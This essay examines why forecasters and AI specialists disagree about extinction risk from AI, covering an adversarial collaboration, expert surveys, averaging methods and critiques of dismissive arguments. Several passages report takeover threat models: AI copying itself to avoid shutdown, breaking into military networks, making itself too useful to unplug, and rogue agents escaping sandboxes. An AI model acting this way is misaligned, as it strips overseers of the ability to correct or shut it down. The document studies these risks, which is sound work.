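The two sides may not have understood each other. In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that tested this in April and May 2023.

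The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 concerned specialists whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views.

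An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The medians were as follows.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humans within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
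| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The discussions caused little of the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how far apart experts generally are. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

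A lack of understanding doesn't explain the gap well, since the participants could summarise each other's arguments. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain it well either. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers might change people's minds about the long-term risk. Most were due to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by only 5%.

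The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of this kind, but theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them. The concerned group cared more about whether research on giving AI systems safe goals was succeeding. So evidence that mattered to one group often mattered little to the other.

Most of the gap came from different beliefs about the longer term. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how long it would take AI to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. These correspond closely to the questions of capability, aims, control and harm. Both groups did expect AI to outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, so they agreed on part of the capability question.

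The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group thought the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Assuming slow change has served superforecasters well on questions that resolve within two years. But that success doesn't show whether the assumption holds for AI over 80 years, which is what the groups disagree about.

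One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because forecasters would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. That explanation is reasonable, but it also suggests that the 11 forecasts in each group weren't fully independent.

### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

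The adversarial collaboration included only 22 people. Surveys reach more researchers but can't take up 80 hours of each person's time. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

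Field reports that 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the detailed results). This is weaker support than it sounds, because 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to consider it.

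Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little.

The least worried respondents tended to know least about AI safety concepts. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less likely they were to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

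This may be true of some people, but the correlation doesn't show it. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so worry may come before familiarity. Or a third factor, such as having friends in the field, may lead to both.

Safety researchers alone could also produce the correlation. In a group of 100 experts, for example, 10 might be safety researchers who all know the concept and all deny that the risks are overstated. Of the other 90, 10 might know the concept and 80 might not, with half of each group saying the risks are overstated. Knowing the concept would then make no difference among these 90. Across all 100, however, 25% of those who know it would say the risks are overstated, compared with 50% of those who don't. The correlation would be −0.20, close to Field's.

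Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. If correlations like these were enough to show why people hold a view, a sceptic could use this one to argue that worry comes from not understanding how AI works.

An experiment is a better way to find out whether learning causes concern, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three warning about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. The passages had no statistically significant effect on their opinions, but the test was weak, because each passage took under five minutes to read and only 87 people got that far. The adversarial collaboration provides stronger evidence. Its sceptics spent many hours on the arguments and questioned AI risk experts, and their median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%.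 They may have been unusually hard to persuade, because the Institute chose them for their low estimates, but they were certainly familiar with the arguments by the end.

Field's survey had a response rate of only about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. He cites a much larger survey by AI Impacts, published in 2024, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. So serious concern isn't limited to safety researchers, though the people who replied to this survey may also differ from those who didn't.

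### Disagreements on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and then compare optimists with pessimists, including pairs who had never met.

For each pair, the models looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two settled everything else. On existential risk, 40% of these concerned what causes what, 26% what will happen, 19% current facts and 11% values. Current facts made up 39% of the guests' premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements.

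According to one comparison, LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks AI systems will keep modifying themselves and that an existential mistake leaves no second chance. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration, like their own study, traced the dispute mainly to causes and forecasts instead of moral values. The similar results are reassuring because the methods were so different. But a podcast host chose the guests whose arguments they studied, and people may reason differently in private. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, which is better evidence that the arguments were extracted accurately than that they were compared accurately.

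The mix of disagreements about AI risk doesn't favour either specialists or superforecasters. Superforecasters practise predicting what will happen, but questions about causes, such as whether training gives a system unwanted goals, are more likely to need a specialist.

### Newer forecasts of AI progress

The Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly collects forecasts about AI from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. These forecasts are a better guide to current opinion about AI progress than those from 2022.

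*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

Specialists did better than superforecasters on the 2022 questions, but apparently they are still too cautious about benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The paper cites results published after the survey closed, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as signs that the median expert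 is substantially underestimating progress.

Specialists and superforecasters now nearly agree on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In 2022, specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median dates of 2050 for specialists and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the specialists gave an 80% chance. The definition requires AI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The questions and the people differ from those of 2022, so the comparison is rough, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect AGI later than specialists do.

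The wording of such questions matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its account of a question about how fast AI would progress after readers noticed that the question asked panellists to predict other panellists' judgments rather than give their own probability for each outcome.

### What short-term accuracy says about a rare event

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. But it would give no chance to any catastrophe that has never happened before, so a method can score well on short-term questions and still be useless for predicting such a catastrophe.

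For example, suppose that 20 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 2% each time, and another says 0%. There is a 67% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0% gets the better score. It would take many more such questions to show reliably who was right, and an existential catastrophe can't happen more than once.

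Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show whose forecast was better. Suppose you think the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right probability that AI causes human extinction by then. If humanity survives AI until 2100, your credence in the 3% should fall only from 0.50 to 0.49. If you instead start with equal credence in the adversarial collaboration's 20% and 0.12%, your credence in the higher figure should fall to 0.44.

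Short-term accuracy is a better guide to the parts of the question that people can check sooner, above all capability. The benchmark results are a reason to trust the specialists somewhat more on how fast AI will improve. But correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress wouldn't bring their extinction estimates close to the specialists'. When the Institute asked participants after the tournament to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

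The estimates were closer over a longer period. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3% and specialists put it at 7%. The groups in the adversarial collaboration also came closest when they considered very bad outcomes over 1,000 years. The dispute is therefore partly about when a disaster might happen. Forecasts that resolve within a few years can help a little with that question, but much less with whether advanced AI systems would have dangerous aims or whether people could control them.

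The evidence doesn't justify treating either group as clearly better on the whole question, so you might take a figure halfway between their estimates. For probabilities this small, the result depends on how you calculate halfway. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. But if you convert them to odds, 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830, and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product), you get about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. For the tournament's 3% and 0.38%, the two methods give 1.7% and 1.1%, so the choice matters much less.

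Someone deciding how to spend money may not need to settle this. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the Institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. After the tournament, the superforecasters were asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, and they put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

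## Do the reasons given for dismissing critics in the AI risk dispute hold up?

Any figure between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% gives both groups some weight. In the wider dispute, people on each side often give the other none, and they usually have a reason: those people don't understand the arguments, or they are in it for the money, or they have read too much science fiction. Some of these charges are true of some people. You can find out how much a charge is worth by asking four questions about it:

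- Does it bear on the person's competence on this question, or only on how far to trust them in general?
- Can you make it without assuming that they are wrong about AI?
- Does it apply to your own side as well?
- Does it justify discounting their opinion, or dismissing it?

The table gives the answers for six common charges.

| Charge | About competence on this question? | Holds without assuming they are wrong? | Applies to both sides? | What it justifies |
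|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know the arguments | Yes | Yes, if they make a specific mistake | Yes | Discounting their opinion |
| They have money or status at stake | No, about honesty | Yes | Yes | Discounting their opinion |
| Their view has a psychological or ideological cause | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Usually nothing |
| Their conclusion is too outlandish | No, about the claim | Only in part | Yes | Asking for more evidence |
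| Their community selects for agreement | No, about what agreement shows | Yes | Yes, though perhaps unequally | Discounting headcounts |
| Their probabilities are too unreliable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Discounting exact figures |

### Who was dissenting in 2026

It is unclear which side is in the minority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with ours) poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It partly relies on the AI Impacts survey, but only 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

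By October 2026, the heads of two leading laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had warned that AI might become uncontrollable, and people in the industry were discussing slowing development. LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that he opposed slowing down (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). LeCun was the dissenter in that argument. But Amodei observed in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026, so an official worried about the risks could still be the dissenter in her own ministry.

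Who counts as a dissenter also depends on the claim. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain disagrees not only with LeCun but also with Amodei, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%. Warnings from the heads of AI laboratories make it harder to treat worry about AI as a fringe view, but they don't show that the worry is correct. These executives watch the same systems improve and follow one another's statements closely, so their warnings are far from independent.

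### Ignorance of the arguments

In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told people to ignore Elon Musk's fears about AI because Musk wasn't a computer scientist. Schmidt thought humans would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out and would turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that by 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it. He was a computer scientist both times, so being one does little to settle who is right about the risk.

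People worried about AI risk make the same charge. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. The host of the podcast Doom Debates said in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that the essay contributed nothing except a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how to revise credences. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, and they discuss scoring rules in some detail. They object that nobody has a good basis for these particular probabilities. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops an alternative view of AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without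 drastic policies. Even if they are wrong, they clearly know what the other side believes.

Field's survey did find that the least worried experts tended to know least about AI safety. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a forum post about how people investigate unusual claims, describes one possible reason. People who find the first arguments unconvincing stop reading, while those who find them convincing continue. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the first round of arguments for some claim, and that 30% of listeners find each round convincing and continue. After three rounds, 27 people are left, and all of them believe the claim. They can truthfully say that everyone who has studied the arguments in full agrees with them, even if the claim is false.

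The charge is much stronger when a critic makes a specific mistake. Swoboda and colleagues look for one in the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which says that humans will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. We could decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, refuse to automate the whole economy, or switch it off. They reply that a superintelligence could copy itself to other computers, break into military networks or make itself too useful to unplug, so the best chance comes before anyone builds one. To take that chance, people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023.

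This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an off switch solves the problem. It is less conclusive against LeCun, who expects AI to improve gradually in many areas, so that no system suddenly acquires all these powers. Swoboda and colleagues derive these powers by defining superintelligence as far better than humans at almost everything. A critic who doubts that such a system will arrive without warning hasn't misunderstood the argument. If a critic is wrong about off switches, that is a reason to discount their opinion on control, but not to ignore what they say about how language models work.

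### Money and status

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who thinks existential risk gets too much attention, has pointed out that some people warning about it are also investing heavily in AI companies. She regards the warnings as a diversion. An AI researcher commenting on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a forum post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, argues that companies such as OpenAI will say human-level AI is close whatever they believe, because they could go bankrupt if investors lost faith.

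A financial motive is a legitimate reason for caution, and you can establish it without taking a view on AI. But it bears on a speaker's honesty, so its importance depends on how much it weakens their statements as evidence. Suppose an executive who is sincerely worried would say so in public 80% of the time. An executive who isn't worried would say so 10% of the time if he gained nothing by it, and 40% of the time if it impressed investors. If you start with a credence of 0.1 that he is worried, his warning should raise it to 0.47 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. The motive makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the warning would be worthless as evidence only if unworried executives gave it as often as worried ones. Another commenter under Chappell's post similarly accepts that the companies have some incentive to lie but denies that their opinion should therefore get zero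 weight.

The charge that executives warn about AI risk for profit is also suspiciously flexible. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down, and that competition may tempt AI companies to do the same. If a desire for profit would explain an executive's silence as well as it explains his warning, knowing that he wants profit doesn't help much in judging the warning.

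People who work on AI risk have interests too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which ran the survey of AI researchers, received money from a fund linked to effective altruism, and that some researchers suspected this had influenced its questions. You can test that suspicion by rewording the questions and asking them again. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. You might take his job into account if he told you his estimate of the risk, but it has no bearing on whether the arguments in their paper are valid, which anyone can judge by reading them.

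Gebru's charge is often part of a larger complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. They think ChatGPT explains the growth of investment in AI better than talk of extinction does. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes, a present harm, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some competition for attention is likely, because one official can't read every report. But even if the complaint were entirely correct, it would concern what people should discuss and fund, not whether the warnings about extinction are true.

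### Diagnosing the other side

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction and considers Amodei "deluded". Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, adds that LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic" and blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Unlike his remarks about Amodei and effective altruism, the sandbox explanation is something engineers can investigate, by checking whether better containment would have prevented the incidents. Their findings could change the mind of someone who has no personal knowledge of Amodei.

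You can call Amodei deluded only if you already think the evidence doesn't support his fears. The charge therefore fails the test of Independence, unless you can show that he would hold the same view whatever the evidence. This is hard to show for most prominent people in the dispute. Hinton became worried only when he changed his mind about how soon AI would surpass people, and Bengio became more hopeful after working on a technical solution.

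Diagnoses also come from within the worried camp. Amodei complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction. Worried people also diagnose sceptics, sometimes politely. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum post, suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't treat extinction as a possible outcome because they have conservative standards of evidence. This explanation leaves open whose standards are right, and it is more useful than delusion because it leads the writer to recommend arguments with a firmer empirical basis.

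Koçak and colleagues analysed podcast interviews and found that, after controlling for topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Pessimists gave slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for optimists. If ideology produced one side's conclusions, you might expect that side to rely more on statements about values, so the similar mix is evidence against ideological explanations. The evidence is weak because people may not state their real reasons, and the researchers make no claims about motives.

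The harshest criticism under Chappell's post is of LessWrong, the forum where many arguments about AI risk developed. One commenter says that it has about 1,000 members in the San Francisco area and has started half a dozen cults in 17 years, and he concludes that its members don't deserve the deference we give climate scientists. If his figures are right, they are a general reason to trust that community's judgment less. But another commenter replies that Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell reached their views outside it. If they did, discrediting LessWrong's members is not enough to justify dismissing concerns about AI risk.

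### Conclusions that sound like science fiction

People usually state the next charge as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," a phrase that the AI researcher who commented on Chappell's post uses repeatedly. He quotes Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas about the powers of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer. Computing seemed to be moving fast then, but the first general-purpose digital computer was still a century away.

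Chappell answers that saying something will happen is very different from saying it has more than a 1% chance of happening. Lovelace's contemporaries could have been 99% sure that progress would soon stall and still have been right to think it might not. Claiming that nobody can rule out superintelligence within ten years is much less extraordinary than claiming that it will arrive by then.

The commenter who cited Hinton and Bengio tries to estimate the chance that human-level AI will arrive in the next decade. He supposes a 25% chance within a century, which averages 2.5% per decade, and cutting that by a factor of five for the next decade still leaves 0.5%. He admits that his 25% may be far too high. He also argues that near-term AI, unlike crystal healing or extrasensory perception, wouldn't violate any known law of physics. This gives readers a way to judge whether a claim is outlandish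 that doesn't depend on their opinion of AI risk.

Very low estimates can be outlandish too. One reader of Chappell's post puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. To hold that estimate, you must be almost certain that everyone with a much higher estimate is wrong. If you allow even one chance in a thousand that someone who says 1% is right, the risk is at least one in 100,000, a hundred times higher than the reader's estimate. Chappell says confident dismissals of AI risk seem "pretty unreasonable" to him, whether they rest on a tiny probability or on a decision to ignore a larger one. Elga allows you to discount opinions outside an appropriate range, but the two sides in this dispute don't agree on the range.

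Some critics find an AI takeover far-fetched and would prefer to work on familiar human failings, such as recklessness and greed. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. They agree that better regulation and more careful engineering would prevent many disasters. But if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to fix human failings is not specific, and working out which failings matter most may require studying the far-fetched scenarios. This seems right, so even someone who finds those scenarios very unlikely can see a reason for a few people to study them.

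### Who joins and who leaves

The strongest argument against the worried side is that people who join it already agree with it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, that the AI safety community is an echo chamber, and that naming a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. They conclude that we shouldn't give "any deference" to that community's views on AI safety.

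The forum post *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* notes that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents to a survey of philosophers. Either the subject attracts believers or studying the arguments produces them, and you can't tell which from the percentages. You could find out by asking people for their opinion before they enter the field and again ten years later.

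Selection doesn't show that the selected group is wrong either. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that researchers who work on general AI probably expect it too early, by roughly decades, because optimists choose that work. AI Impacts deserves credit for considering this, since a later arrival would make the danger less urgent. But in the 2022 tournament both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters, who were the less selected group, underestimated it more.

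Sceptics are also a self-selected group. A superforecaster who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may leave forecasting to work on AI safety, which lowers the average risk estimate among those who remain. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the opposite, that worry about existential risk draws people into forecasting. Both effects are plausible, and nobody seems to have measured their size.

People usually reply that selection affects only the number of believers, so you can avoid the problem by judging the arguments yourself. The best response, from the forecaster Nuño Sempere, is that the arguments reaching us are selected too. A small, clever community has spent years looking for reasons to think AI dangerous, and no comparable group has worked as hard to find reasons to think it safe.

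Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and each should shift your odds towards its side by a factor of 1.5. The worried side has found eight of its ten, and the sceptics have found two of theirs. If you judge all ten known arguments perfectly, the worried side's six extra arguments give odds of about 11 to 1 that AI is dangerous, or a credence of 0.92. If you knew all 20 arguments, your credence would be 0.5.

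Swoboda and colleagues provide some support for Sempere. They found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously develops the case against existential risk, so they had to reconstruct it from interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. Their finding that three popular arguments fall short therefore doesn't show that better ones would. A fair-minded reader can allow for this by lowering her confidence and giving extra attention to careful sceptical work such as *AI as Normal Technology*. But she has no reason to throw out the eight arguments she has already judged good. Nor can she assume that the missing arguments are as strong as the known ones, because people may have looked for them and found nothing worth publishing.

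### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument applies to all the estimates, including low ones. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. An insurer uses past cases, such as accidents involving similar drivers, but no past case resembles extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can use a theory, combining data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with some physics to estimate roughly how often to expect a large one, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

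They argue that a good record wouldn't help, because it couldn't reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better, you would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

People who take the risk seriously have conceded much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest a very low risk, but would cover only today's systems and not the future ones people fear. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026)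 notes that the survey answers range from 0% to 100%. That paper put the same question to 241 language models, but the models learned from what people had written, so their answers are no substitute for evidence.

But if estimates of AI risk are unreliable, low ones are unreliable too. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk and say in a footnote that reasons they might underestimate it are out of scope. They explain that only people who want governments to restrict freedom have to justify their figures. That is a reasonable rule for governments, much like the presumption of innocence in court. But just as an acquittal doesn't prove innocence, the lack of a justified estimate doesn't prove that AI is safe.

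They do say that scoring rules heavily penalize underestimates. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens can get an infinitely bad score. But the penalty comes only if the event occurs, and until then a forecaster who rates rare dangers too low will score slightly better than one who rates them correctly.

One reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, since that is itself a forecast about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay. The same reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if the risk is high.

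*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum post, goes further and says we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. Oddly, this would reduce the influence of forecasters who admit their uncertainty, but not of overconfident ones. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stating probabilities at least lets others keep track of who is right about AI progress. That is true of forecasts that come due soon, but not of forecasts of extinction.

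In May, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposed asking experts about more than probability. Lohn imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is certain to have a star, so your evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which he calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But that single number wouldn't show how much you don't know, which is measured by the gap between 1/6 and 4/6.

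On this approach, a group that puts the risk at 25% and one that puts it at 0.1% could think the evidence *for* catastrophe equally strong and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. Asking about each separately would show where they disagree, but it wouldn't make the answers reliable. Lohn acknowledges that different ways of combining experts' judgments can give very different results. In one of his examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if they don't know how to assign the remaining probability, and about 4% under one common rule if they are sure it belongs to safety.

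### A tenth of the weight

If these charges justify discounting critics but not dismissing them, it matters how much a small weight changes the combined estimate. The table combines the adversarial collaboration's 20% and 0.12% using the two methods that gave halfway figures of about 10% and 1.7%. The first averages the probabilities, and the second takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds.

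| Weight on the 20% estimate | Weight on the 0.12% estimate | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

If you average the two groups' probabilities, giving the worried group a tenth of the weight raises the estimate from 0.12% to about 2.1%, roughly 18 times higher. Giving the sceptics a tenth lowers it only from 20% to 18%, because a tenth of the weight can't reduce the average by more than a tenth. If you average log-odds instead, the sceptics have more influence, and giving the worried group a tenth raises the estimate only from 0.12% to 0.2%.

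The right method depends on what you mean by the weight. If you mean that there is a 10% chance that the worried group understands the problem and a 90% chance that the sceptics do, the right method is to average the probabilities, as you would if you were unsure which of two coins you were about to toss. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if you think both groups partly understand the same evidence and their figures are rough readings of it.

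In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, because a few high estimates dominate the mean. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 1.6%. In the forum discussion, one participant defended the geometric mean of odds as the default but saw a reasonable case for simple averages too. The choice of method can change the combined estimate tenfold, so anyone who reports one should say which method they used.

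Lohn shows that you can discount an expert without moving towards the opposite view. Suppose an expert is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one. If you consider her 30% reliable, you multiply both figures by 0.3, which gives 6% and 24%, and count the other 70% as ignorance. If you dismiss her completely, you are left with 100% ignorance, so you would still need evidence of safety to conclude that AI is safe.

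### Acting on an opinion you discount

You can give an opinion little weight and still have to act on it if the stakes are high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard formula for expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, a probability of 0.12% means 9.6 million expected deaths, 0.2% means 16 million and 2.1% means 168 million. Even someone who ignores the worried group and accepts the sceptics' figure therefore has a serious problem.

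Whether a measure is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk and what would be given up for it. For example, two measures might each reduce the risk by a tenth. One is a programme of safety tests, funded with money that could otherwise save 100,000 lives. The other is a long halt to AI development, which would delay new medicines and lead to ten million deaths.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected lives saved by reducing it by a tenth | Safety tests (cost 100,000 lives) | Long halt (cost 10 million lives) |
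|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 960,000 | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 0.2% | 1.6 million | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 2.1% | 16.8 million | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 20% | 160 million | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

The tests are worthwhile on every estimate in the table, so you don't have to decide whom to trust before paying for them. Whether the halt is worthwhile depends on both the weight and the method of averaging. These costs are invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations. Counting them would make both measures look better.

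Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if extinction is considered bad enough, such reasoning can make a minute probability of it seem to justify any sacrifice. Pascal's wager works this way, since even the smallest chance of eternal punishment is supposed to make belief in God worthwhile. This is a real danger when the probability can be arbitrarily small and the loss arbitrarily large, but it is less of a worry at 0.12%. People insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and this is not usually seen as a form of Pascal's wager.

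Someone can also oppose action without dismissing anybody. The AI researcher who commented on Chappell's post argues that AI safety already gets plenty of money and attention, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to answer the second point. If it is correct, the tests in the table might not reduce the risk, and would then waste money even at 20%. A measure could also make things worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development. A higher estimate of the danger would then strengthen the case against the measure.

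These questions are about what would work, and answering them often takes different expertise from estimating how likely a catastrophe is. An official who gives little weight to a safety researcher's estimate of 20% may still want that researcher to design the tests. An official who thinks LeCun is too relaxed about extinction could still ask him whether better sandboxes would have stopped the rogue agents.
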